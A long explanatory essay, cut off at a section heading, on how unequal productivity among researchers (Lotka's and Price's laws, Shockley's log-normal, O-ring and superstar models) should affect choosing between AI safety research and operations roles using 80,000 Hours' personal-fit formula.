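# Unequal research output and the choice of an AI safety role

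## Why would unequal output change which AI safety role to choose?

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm through accidents, misuse or aims their makers never intended. People who want to work in it can do research, write software, work on policy or help run an organisation. Career advisers often tell them to give great weight to how good they would be at each job, sometimes enough to pass over a job that matters more. This is largely because in many kinds of work a few people produce several times as much as their colleagues, so there is a lot to gain from being one of them.

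Suppose someone has two job offers. One is to work as an alignment researcher, studying how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, and she expects to be about average at it. The other is to run operations or build software at a safety organisation, and she expects to be excellent at that. She also believes that research matters more, so she has to weigh its importance against how much better she would be at the other job.

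The jobs overlap more than you would expect from their names. *AI safety technical research*, a career review by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on doing good through their work, describes technical research as ranging from experiments on existing models to mathematics about future ones. Research leads propose projects and set direction, while contributors carry the projects out. Many contributors on the experimental side are software engineers. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research* describes policy researchers as working out which rules would reduce the largest risks and which of those could pass. Inside government, staff draft the bills and turn them into enforceable rules. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* argues that difficulty with this step often holds policy back more than a lack of good ideas.

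80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well* covers operations roles beyond payroll and office leases: chief operating officers, chiefs of staff (who take on some of an executive's work), recruiters, and managers of programmes and research projects. Much of what they produce appears as other people's output.

In *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, Zurek (2026) counted the skills attached to three years of postings on 80,000 Hours' job board. Research appeared in 43% of them, policy in 24%, software engineering in 21% and operations in 19%. A posting could have several skills, and about a tenth had both research and software engineering. These figures give a rough sense of proportion, but they probably understate the need for management skills because employers fill many senior posts without advertising.

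### The formula

80,000 Hours, in *Personal fit*, puts the case for excelling as a multiplication:

total impact = (average impact of the option) × (personal fit)

Personal fit is a person's likely long-run output in a role divided by the average output of the others likely to take it. Someone with a fit of 2 is likely to produce twice as much as the average entrant. Role importance is the role's average impact, meaning the value that a person of average output produces there.

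80,000 Hours gives the example of someone who expects to be average in option A but in the top 30% in option B. If the top 30% produce twice as much as the average, B could be the better choice even when A is up to two times as important. Whether the top 30% produce that much depends on the field. Dividing the better fit by the worse one gives the break-even ratio, here two, which is how many times more important the other role must be before it becomes the better choice despite the worse fit. Suppose the woman with two offers has a fit of 2 in operations and 1 in research. If research is 1.5 times as important, operations is the better choice by 2 to 1.5. If research is three times as important, research is the better choice.

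80,000 Hours adds that people near the top are harder to replace. Replaceability is how much of a role's output would have happened anyway because someone else would have filled the role. If an average researcher turns down a job and the next candidate is nearly as good, the world loses little. An organisation that fails to hire an outstanding head of operations may lose a lot more, but only if the runner-up is much worse.

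80,000 Hours stopped updating the series that includes this article in 2023, and a notice at the top of the article refers readers to the career guide. The current guide's chapter *How to find the right career for you* keeps the multiplication but gives a lower estimate of how well job performance can be predicted. The old article put the correlation between the best predictors and job performance at 0.5 to 0.65, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The guide relies on a 2022 reanalysis of research in the same tradition, which found a correlation of 0.42 for the best method, a structured interview.

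The guide also says it would never recommend a high-impact job to someone who would be bad at it, and that someone unsure which of several promising options is best should usually take the one that suits them. Neither piece of advice quite fits the woman with two offers. She would be average at research, not bad at it, and she has a view about which job matters more, so she has to put numbers into the formula.

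Those numbers favor operations for her only if output is very unequal and the inequality reflects value, not only credit. She must also be able to foresee part of that inequality, and her standing must differ between the two jobs. Finally, her gain in fit from choosing operations must be at least as large as any advantage research has in importance.

### What "very unequal" means

Here are two imaginary groups of ten people. Each group produces 100 units in all.

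| Group | Output of each person | Mean | Median | Share of the top person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 7, 8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 11, 11, 12, 13 | 10 | 10 | 13% |
| Log-normal | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 10, 13, 19, 34 | 10 | 6.5 | 34% |

In the bell-curve group, people's output is spread symmetrically around the mean, as height is, and each step up the ranking adds a little output. In the log-normal group, the logarithm of output follows a bell curve, so each step up multiplies output. The standard deviation of that curve, written σ, is about 1, so moving up one standard deviation multiplies output by about 2.7.

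The mean is the total output divided by the number of people, and the median is the output of the person in the middle. They are equal in the first group but differ in the second, where only three of the ten people produce more than the mean. The last column gives a top share, which is the fraction of all output that the most productive people produce, here the top 10%.

A distribution is heavy-tailed when a few very large values make up a large share of the total. Daniel and Todd, in *How much does performance differ between people?* (2021), illustrate this with people walking into a room. The next person to set a record for height will probably beat the old one by a centimetre or two, while the next to set a record for wealth may own more than everybody else in the room combined. They advise asking how heavy a tail is rather than whether there is one, since the top 1% produced anywhere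 from 4% to over 80% of the total in the fields they reviewed.

The type of distribution alone does not determine how unequal output is. In the online discussion of *How much does performance differ between people*, one commenter simulated several log-normal distributions and found that the top 1% held 1.3% of the total when σ was 0.1, and 9.5% when σ was 1. The distribution with σ at 0.1 is hard to tell from a bell curve. Another common candidate is the power law, in which the frequency of a value x is proportional to x raised to a fixed negative power, and which can give the extreme top an even larger share. In a 2009 review cited by Daniel and Todd, the reviewers examined 24 data sets that earlier papers had described as power laws and could be confident of that description for only one.

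Unequal output is a reason to leave research for operations only if the output in operations is unequal. If operations work resembles the first group in the table, the best of ten operations managers produces 13 against a mean of 10. That is a fit of 1.3, so research needs to be only a little more important to be the better choice. If it resembles the second group, the best of ten has a fit of 3.4. The well-known figures about star scientists (researchers whose output is far above that of their peers, by a criterion that each study sets) do not by themselves show that anyone should leave science for operations, because they measure output in research.

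Inequality among researchers also affects the calculation because "average" can mean the mean or the median. If research looks like the second group and she would be in the middle, she would produce 6.5 rather than the mean of 10, which is a fit of 0.65. Even a fit of 1.3 in operations then gives a break-even ratio of 2. 80,000 Hours has not been consistent about which it means. The old article compares a person with the average of the others, while 80,000 Hours now speaks mostly of the typical person in the field. These benchmarks differ in a very unequal field, so anyone using the formula has to pick one and use it for both jobs and for role importance.

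Advisers sometimes overstate how much more people at a higher rank produce. In *How much do people differ in productivity?*, 80,000 Hours suggests that in a field such as scientific research, going from the 80th percentile to the 90th or 95th could make expected output several times higher. With a σ of 1, output at the 90th percentile is 1.6 times that at the 80th, and output at the 95th is 2.2 times. For output to triple between the 80th and the 90th, σ would have to be about 2.5, and the top 1% would then produce more than half of all output. Start-up founders may be that unequal, but scientists are not by the usual measures. Among scientists with long careers, Daniel and Todd put the top 1%'s share of citations at around 7%.

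### Value or credit

Citations, sales and prizes are easy to count, but they measure success, which can exaggerate small differences in the work. Daniel and Todd report that among bestselling authors, the top 1% stay on the *New York Times* list more than 25 times as long as the median author. A commenter in the same discussion doubted that such authors are 25 times as talented. A slightly better book with slightly better marketing can take most of a market, and citations can concentrate in the same way when researchers cite a paper because others have cited it.

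Another commenter put the problem in terms of funding. Suppose the best scientist in a field gets 1,000 more citations than the second best. If a funder backs the second best instead, the work is probably not much worse, and the best scientist may use it anyway.

The reply in the report's defense was that someone who wants to improve the world cares about results, even when they come from luck or popularity. This is partly right, since a book that reaches a million readers does more than an equally good one that reaches a thousand. But if the second-best work would have reached the same readers had the best not existed, the person who produced the best work gets the credit while adding little. In such cases, a career plan based on citation counts would overestimate the gain from excelling.

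### Past output and expected output

A lottery shows why unequal results need not matter to someone choosing a job. If ten people each buy one ticket for a single prize of 100, one ends up with 100 and nine with nothing, which is more unequal than either group in the table. Yet before the draw, each had the same expected winnings of 10. Past output is what people actually produced, which depends partly on luck. Only expected output, which is what one can predict before the work is done, can guide a choice.

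In most work, output is partly predictable. Suppose a test had imperfectly sorted the ten people in the log-normal group into a stronger five and a weaker five before they started. The stronger five then produced 34, 13, 7, 5 and 3, an average of 12.4, and the weaker five produced 19, 10, 6, 2 and 1, an average of 7.6. Although individual output ranged from 1 to 34, a person placed in the stronger five could have expected to produce only about 1.6 times as much as a person placed in the weaker five.

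Daniel and Todd's best guess is that expected output is still heavy-tailed in complex work whose results can spread without limit, though less so than past output. They call this debatable and say the review made them a little less confident of it. They also point out that such doubt weakens the case for excelling but doesn't remove it. If the woman with two offers thinks it equally likely that excelling in operations means a fit of 1.3 or of 3.4, her expected fit is the average, about 2.4.

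In its current guide, 80,000 Hours tells readers that fit matters even more than they think, but also that they cannot work out in advance what they will be good at. It suggests trying things with little commitment, by talking to people in the field, doing a project of a few weeks, and applying for jobs to see who makes an offer. So a reader's belief that she would be excellent at operations should count for much less if she has never done any.

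### Two jobs, one person

Fit only helps someone choose between jobs if it differs between them. Someone who would be twice as productive as the average in both research and operations can choose whichever job is more important. Choosing the less important job makes sense only if they would be more productive in it, relative to the average, than in the other.

The choice can also depend on who else is available. The EA Forum's *Personal fit*, an entry on a discussion site for people trying to do the most good they can, points out that fit measures absolute advantage, and that comparative advantage matters once people can coordinate. Suppose an operations job and a research job are equally important, and a candidate has a fit of 2 in operations and 1.5 in research. Her colleague has a fit of 1.8 in operations and 0.5 in research. If each takes one job, their combined output is 3.3 with her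 in research and 2.5 with her in operations. She should take the research job even though her own fit is higher in operations, because she is three times as good as her colleague at research and only slightly better at operations.

People in the field disagree about how much the jobs differ in importance. In *AGI safety career advice*, Ngo (2023) gives the opinion, without figures, that the gap between a great and a mediocre fit "swamps other differences" in impact between most pairs of safety jobs. 80,000 Hours takes a similar view of technical research. It says lead roles probably have more impact in general, but what a person achieves in any role depends mostly on her fit.

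Operations may be no less important than research. 80,000 Hours argues that someone great at operations can multiply the output of an entire team, and its *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) describes such support roles as neglected. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports a survey in which the field's leaders found chiefs of staff among the hardest people to hire. That shortage is weaker evidence of importance than it looks, since a job can be hard to fill and still not matter much. But if operations were as important as research, the woman with two offers would have no dilemma.

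Levin (2022), in *Even more early career EAs should try AI safety technical*, takes the opposite starting point from Ngo. His rule is to start with the most important work and move down the list only with good evidence that the difference in fit outweighs the difference in importance. He argues that if technical research is more than ten times as valuable as policy work, adding 0.01% to the field's research is better than adding 0.1% to its policy work. This is the same multiplication with a larger number for importance, and Levin grants that being world-class at something less important could still be the better choice. In a note added to the post in May 2023, he stood by the rule but said he now thought most people early in their careers should try governance, because policy seemed more tractable than before and alignment research less so.

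## How unequal is the output of researchers?

Researchers sign their papers, so we can use an index to count how many each of them wrote. In 1926, the American statistician Alfred Lotka did this with the 1907 to 1916 index of *Chemical Abstracts*, a journal that summarises chemistry papers. He counted the entries under each surname beginning with A or B. *Lotka's Inverse Square Law of Scientific Productivity* (Bensman and Smolinsky, 2016) re-examines his data, which covered 6,891 authors and 22,934 papers. Of those authors, 3,991 (57.9%) had one paper each, while the Swiss biochemist Emil Abderhalden had 346.

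### Lotka's law

Lotka noticed that roughly a quarter as many authors had two papers as had one, and roughly a ninth as many had three. His law is that the number of authors with n papers is proportional to 1/n², which is a power law with an exponent of 2.

To turn this into percentages, we divide by the infinite sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …, which is π²/6, or about 1.645. Authors with one paper therefore make up 1/1.645 of the total, or about 61%, and the share with n papers is that 61% divided by n².

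| Papers | Authors, relative to those with one paper | Share of all authors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60.8% |
| 2 | 1/4 | 15.2% |
| 3 | 1/9 | 6.8% |
| 4 | 1/16 | 3.8% |
| 5 | 1/25 | 2.4% |
| 6 or more | | 11.0% |

Bensman and Smolinsky have different numbers for this step. Of 1,000 authors, they give 600 with one paper, 250 with two, 111 with three and 63 with four. These numbers are mistaken, because the four groups add up to more than 1,000 people. To get the 250, they took a quarter of all 1,000 authors instead of a quarter of the 600 with one paper.

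Lotka's best-fitting exponent for the chemists was 1.888. For 1,325 physicists, whom he took from a history of the field's outstanding contributions up to 1900, it was 2.021. He found both by plotting the counts on logarithmic axes, where a power law is a straight line, and measuring the slope. But he first left out chemists with more than 30 papers and physicists with more than 17, because there were so few of them that their points scattered widely. The excluded chemists had written a sixth of all the papers in the chemistry data.

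This omission greatly affects estimates of how much the most prolific people produce. Under a 1/n² law, authors with 30 to 60 papers write about as many in total as authors with 60 to 120, and the same is true of each further doubling, so the total keeps growing as the range widens. The law implies that the top 1% of authors write about 10% of all papers if nobody can write more than 30, and about 30% if the maximum is 346.

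The exponent also varies with the field and the search method. Ahmad, Batcha and Jahina (2019), in *Testing Lotka's Law and Pattern of Author Productivity*, cite a 1979 study that put it at 3 for computer science, and another from the same year that used a larger collection of journals and found Lotka's 2. For papers on artificial intelligence from 2008 to 2017, they found an exponent of 2.84, with about 81% of authors having a single paper. But they searched one database for the words "artificial intelligence", so they missed anything else those people wrote. *Discrete power law with exponential cutoff and Lotka's Law* (2015) quotes an earlier reviewer who judged that most large datasets fail formal tests of Lotka's formula. The formula roughly describes how many people publish once or twice, but it is a poor guide to the output of the most prolific authors.

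### Price's law

According to *A Bibliometric Analysis of Nurses' Job Satisfaction From 2004 to 2023*, the historian of science Derek de Solla Price claimed that half the papers on a topic come from a group about as large as the square root of the number of authors. In a field of 100 authors, that group would be 10 people, or 10%. In a field of 10,000, it would be 100 people, or 1%, so large fields should be far more unequal than small ones.

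Research output is less unequal than Price's law predicts. Under that law, the number of people who write half the papers is the square root of the total number of authors. *Global trends and thematic evolution in online consultation with digital health technologies* covers a literature with 14,660 authors, so about 121 people should have written half the papers, but the 309 most prolific wrote 24%. In *Top Research Performance Over Time*, Kwiek and Roszka (2024) studied 152,043 Polish scientists, so about 390 should have produced half the output, but the top 1%, about 1,520 people, produced only about 10%. In 14 of the 15 disciplines they examined for 2016 to 2021, even the top 10% produced less than half.

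Some papers that report a match with Price's law have tested a looser claim. The one on nurses' job satisfaction counts 3,124 "core" authors, who wrote 63% of the articles, and concludes that the field exceeds Price's standard. But Price's law sets the size of the core at the square root of the total number of authors, so a core of 3,124 would require nearly ten million authors, far more than have written about nurses' job satisfaction.

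### Shockley's laboratories

Lotka's chemists included anyone whose name had got into the index once. Someone choosing a job would rather know how much colleagues differ, and William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor, looked into that while managing a research group at Bell Labs. *Productivity of a Scientist*, a chapter of the textbook *The Science of Science*, describes how he collected the publication records of staff at national laboratories such as Los Alamos and Brookhaven. In results he published in 1957, the number of papers per person, N, followed a log-normal distribution:

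P(N) = 1 / (Nσ√(2π)) × exp(−(ln N − μ)² / 2σ²)

Here μ and σ are the average and spread of the logarithm of N, so the median researcher has e^μ papers. Most of the staff published very little and a few published many times the average, which Shockley attributed to several separate abilities multiplying together. Pay varied much less, with the best-paid people earning at most 50% to 100% more than their peers.

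Later counts also fit a log-normal curve. The chapter shows that the curve is close to the data for more than 3 million authors in a database of scientific and technical papers from 1969 to 2004. *Causal asymmetry suggests productivity underlies scientific collaboration* (Frota, Sampaio Filho and colleagues, 2026) reports a log-normal among 26,876 Brazilian researchers who had held a competitive national fellowship. Those researchers averaged about 90 papers each, so the shape does not depend on including people who publish once and leave.

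### Power law or log-normal?

Lotka and Shockley could both have had good data and still disagreed about the curve. A log-normal curve bends on logarithmic axes, but it can bend very slowly. Its slope at N papers is −(1 + (ln N − μ)/σ²). With μ at 0 and σ at 2, the slope goes from −1.6 at ten papers to −2.2 at a hundred, and a straight line fitted to that range would give an exponent of about 2. The log-normal and the straight line differ clearly only among the most prolific authors, who are few and whose data Lotka discarded. Bensman and Smolinsky note that statisticians now consider his straight-line method unreliable.

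In *Methods for measuring the citations and productivity of scientists*, Petersen, Wang and Stanley (2010) fitted a log-normal curve to most authors in six leading journals and a power law to the most productive 8% or so.

Whether research output follows a log-normal or a power law hardly matters for choosing a career, because the two differ mainly at an extreme too rare to plan around. In Daniel and Todd's tables, the top 1% get about 7% of the total under both a log-normal fitted to physicists' citations and a power law fitted to leading film directors' box-office takings. The top 0.01% get 0.2% of the citations but 0.5% of the takings.

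Top shares avoid the dispute because one can calculate them from raw counts without choosing a curve. They also convert easily into the terms used in the career formula. If the top 10% of a group produce 24% of the output, they average 2.4 times the mean. This multiple is personal fit measured by past output, though it includes luck that nobody could have foreseen.

Where a log-normal does fit, its σ determines the share of the total held by any top group. That share is Φ(σ − z), where Φ(x) is the fraction of a bell curve below x standard deviations, and z marks where the top group begins (2.33 for the top 1%, 1.28 for the top 10%). For physicists with long careers, σ is 0.57 for papers and 0.87 for citations, which implies that the top 1% have 4.0% of the papers and 7.2% of the citations.

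### How the top shares compare

Daniel and Todd calculated the shares below from fitted curves, except for the last row, which corrects the one above it.

| Output | People counted | Top 10% | Top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | Physicists with long careers | 24% | 4.0% |
| Citations | Physicists with long careers | 34% | 7.2% |
| Citations in *Nature*, split among co-authors | *Nature* authors above a threshold | 51% | 26% |
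| Work in medium-complexity jobs, as published | Job applicants | 31% | 3.7% |
| Work in medium-complexity jobs, corrected | Job applicants | 16% | 1.9% |

The published figure for medium-complexity jobs, such as a cook's, is that the top 1% produce 3.7% of output, which cannot be right. Daniel and Todd compare it with the physicists' 4.0% to argue that a heavy-tailed distribution can differ only modestly from a bell curve. But a 3.7% share would mean that the top 1% of cooks average 3.7 times the mean, while another of their tables puts even the top cook in ten thousand at only 2.2 times the median (which equals the mean on a bell curve). They also give the standard deviation as 32% of the mean. On a bell curve with that standard deviation, the top 1% average 1.85 times the mean, so the published shares are twice what they should be.

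After the correction, output varies more among physicists than among cooks. The top 1% of physicists write four times the mean number of papers, while the top 1% of cooks do less than twice the mean amount of work. For the top 10%, a more realistic ambition, output is 2.4 times the mean for physicists and 1.6 times for cooks. If the woman with two offers expected to be in the top 10% at a job where output is as equal as in cooking, and exactly average at research, the break-even ratio would be only 1.6.

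The median physicist falls short of the mean, at 0.85 of it for papers and 0.69 for citations on a log-normal with these spreads.

### Who is in the count

Daniel and Todd took the table's figures for physicists from a 2016 study of 2,887 people who had published in the *Physical Review* journals for at least 20 years, with at least ten papers and no gap of more than about five years. The study therefore excluded anyone who wrote two papers as a student and then left research.

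The top 1% have a larger share when the sample includes everybody who publishes. The University of Copenhagen's *Research literature increasingly dominated by a few 'elite researchers'* describes Mathias Wullum Nielsen and Jens Peter Andersen's analysis of 26 million articles by 4 million authors in the natural and medical sciences. The top 1% received 21% of all citations in 2015, three times the share among the long-career physicists.

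Adding occasional authors can produce a gap of that size by itself. Imagine 100 career researchers who have written 5,000 papers. The most prolific wrote 4% of the papers and the top ten wrote 24%, as among the physicists. Now add 900 people who wrote one paper each. The top 1% is now ten people, and their 1,200 papers are 20% of the new total of 5,900. The share of the top 1% has risen from 4% to 20%, although nobody has written any more papers.

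Someone deciding whether to enter research wants to compare herself with the others likely to take the job over the long run. Some of them will leave early, so the physicists with long careers are too select a group, while a list of everyone who ever co-authored a paper is too broad because it includes many people who never meant to be researchers.

Measured inequality also depends on the mix of fields and ages in the sample. *Productivity of a Scientist* reports that university teachers in US doctoral departments published an average of 1.2 papers in five years in history and 10.5 in chemistry. Historians write books, so pooling them with chemists would make output look more unequal even if all historians were equally productive. Frota and colleagues compared people at similar career ages and found that inequality in papers rose steadily as careers advanced. A sample of senior researchers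 will therefore tend to look more unequal than a sample of people a few years out of their doctorates.

### What the count measures

Citations are more concentrated than papers because a researcher's citation total depends on both how many papers she writes and how often people cite each one, and both vary between researchers. Citation counts and paper counts can also pick out different people. In Petersen and colleagues' citation ranking for the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the author in first place has 59 papers and the author in third has one.

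Credit for joint work is harder to assign. Mingers and Leydesdorff (2015), in *A Review of Theory and Practice in Scientometrics*, mention a 2012 paper announcing the discovery of the Higgs boson, which had 2,932 authors. Ordinary counting credits each author with one paper. Splitting the credit equally gives each 1/2,932 of a paper, which is surely closer to the truth on average, though it gives too little credit to whoever did the most.

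The *Nature* figure comes from a measure of this kind. Petersen and colleagues divided each paper's citations by the average for papers in the same journal and year, then split the result equally among its authors. An author's score is the sum of these shares across all their papers in that journal, so the *Nature* score of someone with one paper there and fifty elsewhere counts only the *Nature* paper.

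The 26% figure also comes from a power law that covers only *Nature* authors who scored above 1, about a tenth of the careers in the data. The top 1% of that group is therefore about one in a thousand of all the careers. Daniel and Todd suspect that output is more unequal in more highly selected groups, though they do not know how generally this holds. Counting all *Nature* authors would not make the figure smaller. A rough calculation from Petersen and colleagues' averages gives the top 1% of all *Nature* authors more than a third of the citation credit, because the nine-tenths left out of the power law add many people but little credit. Both figures are shares of one journal's citations, which is a very different measure from a share of useful research.

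### The scientists who publish every year

In *Estimates of the Continuously Publishing Core in the Scientific Workforce*, Ioannidis, Boyack and Klavans (2014) searched Scopus, a large database of scientific literature, for people who had published something every year from 1996 to 2011. Of about 15 million authors, 150,608 had done so, just under 1%. Their names were on 41.7% of all the papers and on 87.1% of the papers with more than 1,000 citations.

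The 41.7% includes every paper with at least one author in this core, so it doesn't show that 1% of scientists did 42% of the work. If a professor in the core puts her name on a student's paper, the whole paper counts. The averages reported by Ioannidis and colleagues allow a better comparison. Members of the core had 122.7 papers each, which makes about 18.5 million author credits. The other 15 million people had 4.9 each, or about 73.5 million credits. The core therefore had about 20% of the credits. This still gives every co-author full credit for a paper, and dividing each paper among its authors would change the figure again if the core worked in larger or smaller teams than other people.

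The comparison group also makes the core look more exceptional than it is. More than half of all the author records had papers in only one year. Nobody who began publishing in 1997 could qualify for the core, however good they were. Authors who missed exactly one of the sixteen years averaged 62 papers, about half the core's average but nearly thirteen times the average for everyone outside it. Output also varied a lot within the core. The median member had 94 papers, a tenth of members had 50 or fewer, and the top 1% had at least 528.

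### The latest counts

*Top performers and top journals* (Kwiek and Roszka, 2026), the most recent large study of top performers, is again from Poland. It compares the most productive 10% of scientists with the other 90% in each of 15 disciplines, using 433,546 articles published by 144,314 people between 1992 and 2021. Its measure of productivity gives more weight to papers in more prestigious journals.

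The top tenth's advantage lay almost entirely in the most prestigious 10% of journals. This is some evidence that the most productive scientists are not just publishing more minor papers. But publishing in top journals helps to put someone in the top tenth, so part of the result comes from how the top tenth is defined. Journal prestige is also an imperfect sign of a paper's quality, and a worse sign of its value to the world.

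For plain output, the new paper cites the pair's 2024 study for the finding that the top 10% of researchers produce about half of Poland's research and the top 1% about 10%, with little change over three decades. The 2024 study put the top 10%'s share nearer 45%. *The European research elite* (2025) reports almost the same figure, 45.9% of journal articles, from a survey of academics in 11 European countries. So the top 10% in these broad populations average about 4.5 times the mean, compared with 2.4 times among the long-career physicists. I expect most of that difference comes from which researchers are counted.

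Citations have become more concentrated, though the Polish shares of papers have held steady. In Nielsen and Andersen's data, the top 1%'s share of citations rose from 14% in 2000 to 21% in 2015. Nielsen and Andersen did not test why, but they suggest that more researchers now have short careers or play minor parts in large projects. Both changes would add people with few citations to the count, like the 900 occasional authors in the example above.

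Average output can hide such changes, as it does in computer science, the field closest to most technical AI safety research. In *Behind the Paper Explosion*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) divided credit for each paper equally among its authors and followed the field from 2010 to 2025. Nearly all the growth in papers came from growth in the number of authors, and output per author hardly changed. But people who published in both 2021 and 2025 increased their output on average, while newcomers with fewer papers pulled the overall average down. The increases were very uneven. Even among authors who had published about the same amount between 2018 and 2020, the gaps in output had widened by 2025.

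## Why is research output so unequal?

Shockley also tried to explain the log-normal curve he had found in the laboratories' records. A paper has to get past a series of hurdles before it appears, and a researcher can fail at any of them. *Productivity of a Scientist* gives his list, which runs roughly as follows:

1. finding a good problem
2. making progress on it
3. recognising a result worth having
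4. knowing when to stop and write up
5. writing well enough
6. learning from criticism
7. having the determination to submit the paper
8. making the changes that the journal asks for

### The hurdle model

Suppose a researcher clears the first hurdle with probability p₁, the second with probability p₂, and so on. If failing at any hurdle means no paper, her output N is proportional to her chance of clearing all eight:

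N ∝ p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × … × p₈

Someone who is twice as good as a colleague at three hurdles, and equal at the other five, therefore publishes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times as much. If output were the average of the eight abilities instead of their product, the same person would publish only 1.4 times as much. Shockley's own example was a researcher 50% above average at every hurdle, whose output would be 1.5⁸, or about 26 times the average.

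Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so ln N is ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p₈, plus a constant. A sum of many independent quantities tends towards a bell curve as long as no single one dominates, so N tends towards a log-normal. If the logarithm of each factor has a standard deviation of s, the σ of the product is s√8. The long-career physicists had a σ of 0.57 for papers, which requires an s of only 0.2. With that s, a physicist one standard deviation above the middle at some hurdle would be 22% better at it than the physicist in the middle.

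That calculation treats the eight abilities as unrelated, but someone who thinks clearly will probably choose better problems and write better papers. Daniel and Todd note that people who do well at one cognitive task tend to do well at others. If the logarithms of any two abilities have correlation r, then σ² = 8s²(1 + 7r). With s still at 0.2, a modest r of 0.3 raises σ from 0.57 to 1.0 and the top 1%'s share from 4% to about 9%. Correlation can also change the shape of the curve. Daniel and Todd warn that a product of many factors may not be log-normal, and can follow a power law if it has a positive minimum or if the number of factors varies at random.

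One factor near zero makes the whole product small. Someone whose chance at one hurdle is 0.05 instead of 0.5 publishes a tenth as much, however good she is at the rest, and someone who never submits a paper publishes nothing. A log-normal distribution cannot include people who publish nothing, because zero has no logarithm, but they were common in Shockley's data. At Los Alamos, 161 men published 258 papers in four years, and more than a third published none.

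Zener (1968), in *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity*, modified the model to allow for values close to zero by assuming that each factor was equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and a maximum. Each factor then averages half its maximum, so with n factors the most productive person possible has 2ⁿ times the average output. A version with three factors fitted the Los Alamos records well. The men there averaged 1.6 papers, so the maximum in this version is eight times that, or about 13. The top 10% write 38% of the papers and the top 1% write 6%. Zener found that the curve approaches a log-normal only when there are many factors, and that his version reproduced the ways Shockley's data departed from a log-normal.

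Shockley was pleased with the number three because he had long told students that research takes curiosity, an ability to learn and intellectual vigour. But his data include no measure of these qualities, and eight factors that each varied less could have produced nearly the same spread. He called his explanations speculations. His other explanation was that people differ slightly in how many ideas they can hold in mind at once. Four ideas can form 11 combinations of two or more, while six can form 57.

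Daniel and Todd also cite some evidence against multiplying. A 1998 analysis of four data sets and a 2017 meta-analysis both found that the effects of traits such as intelligence and personality on job performance add up, which produces much thinner tails. Most of this evidence comes from ordinary jobs, though, so it counts more against a hurdle model of office work than against one of physics.

Where the model holds, most of the inequality it produces reflects real differences in usefulness, since an unfinished experiment helps no one. The last two hurdles are an exception, because a result that a researcher has shared with colleagues may do most of its good before any journal accepts it.

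People often take the model as advice to work on their weakest point. *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*, a blog post by an ecologist, recommends asking which hurdle holds you back across all your papers, and points out that two of the eight are about coping with rejection. A fixed increase does help more at a weak point, since raising a chance from 0.2 to 0.3 multiplies output by 1.5, while raising one from 0.8 to 0.9 multiplies it by 1.125. But doubling any factor doubles output, so a weak point is the better target only if it is easier to improve by the same proportion. A commenter on the post added that a co-author can clear a hurdle for you. A newcomer who writes badly may do better to find a partner who writes well and spend her own time on experiments. If she gives up after every harsh review, she will probably do the same in any collaboration, so that habit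 is worth fixing.

### O-ring production

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer applied similar arithmetic to production in which a failure at any one of many steps ruins the whole product. He called this the O-ring theory, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. If each project has 20 steps, a team that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 36% of its projects, while a team that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 82%.

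When different people do the steps of a project, the value of one person's care depends on everyone else's. Suppose two people succeed 90% of the time and two succeed 50% of the time, and they work in pairs on two-step projects. If like is paired with like, the pairs succeed 81% and 25% of the time, so they finish an average of 1.06 projects in total when each pair attempts one. Mixed pairs each succeed 45% of the time, so together they finish an average of 0.90. Total output is therefore highest when able people work together, and Kremer's theory predicts that they will gather in the same few organisations. A person's record also partly reflects her colleagues, since the strong pair finishes more than three times as many projects as the weak pair, although its members are only 1.8 times as reliable.

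These differences are in value, since the shuttle either flies or explodes, but credit is hard to divide because every step was necessary. The lesson for a newcomer is to be dependable and to join other dependable people. For the woman with two offers, suppose a typical operations manager gets the operations part of a project right 90% of the time and she would get it right 99% of the time. Her team would then finish 10% more projects. If she never made a mistake, it would still finish only 11% more. O-ring production gives her a large advantage in operations only if ordinary managers often fail.

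### Cumulative advantage

Small early leads can also grow. The sociologist Robert Merton described how this happens among scientists in 1968 and called it the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew that says those who have will be given more. *Cumulative Advantage* (Aguinis, O'Boyle and colleagues, 2016) illustrates it with American football. A receiver who has caught many passes gets more passes thrown to him, so he catches still more without becoming faster. Similarly, a researcher who publishes early may get a lighter teaching load, better equipment and more productive collaborators, and editors may be more receptive to her next paper.

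Luck alone can start the process. Suppose two equally able researchers have one success each, and each new grant goes to one of them with a probability equal to her share of all successes so far. Whoever wins the first grant has two of the three successes, and so a two-in-three chance of winning the next. After many grants, the split is equally likely to fall anywhere between all for one and all for the other. Half the time, one of them ends up with at least three times as many grants as the other. If a coin toss decided each grant instead, they would end up with nearly equal shares.

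The ratio between two people's output widens only if the leader's output grows at a faster percentage rate. If both grow by 10% a year, someone who starts 20% ahead stays 20% ahead. If the leader's output grows by 15% a year instead, the ratio more than doubles in 20 years.

The grants in this example pay for research, so the winner's longer list of papers reflects more work, not just reputation. But the loser would have done equally good work with the same money. If funders favor the better researcher, total output rises, though by less than the difference between the two records. A newcomer has good reason to look for a strong first team and to finish a project early. But when she estimates how much good she would do, she should subtract what others would have done with the money and attention she would receive.

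### Superstar markets

The economist Sherwin Rosen argued in 1981 that a few sellers take most of the sales in some markets because an inferior product is a poor substitute for a better one and because serving another customer costs almost nothing.

Suppose two textbooks have the same price, but students learn 5% more from one of them. Of 1,000 students, 900 buy the better book and 100 buy the other, so the better book's author outsells her rival nine to one. If each student gets 105 units of benefit from her book and 100 from the other, she appears to have contributed 94,500 units. But without her book, those 900 students would have bought the other one and received 90,000 units. She has therefore added 4,500 units, about a twentieth of her apparent contribution.

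If there had been no other textbook, she would have added the full 94,500. So the mechanism creates mostly value when there is no close second, but otherwise it creates mostly credit. Someone new to a research field should care more about finding a useful problem that nobody else would solve soon than about narrowly beating the leading group on a popular one.

### Which kinds of work have heavy tails?

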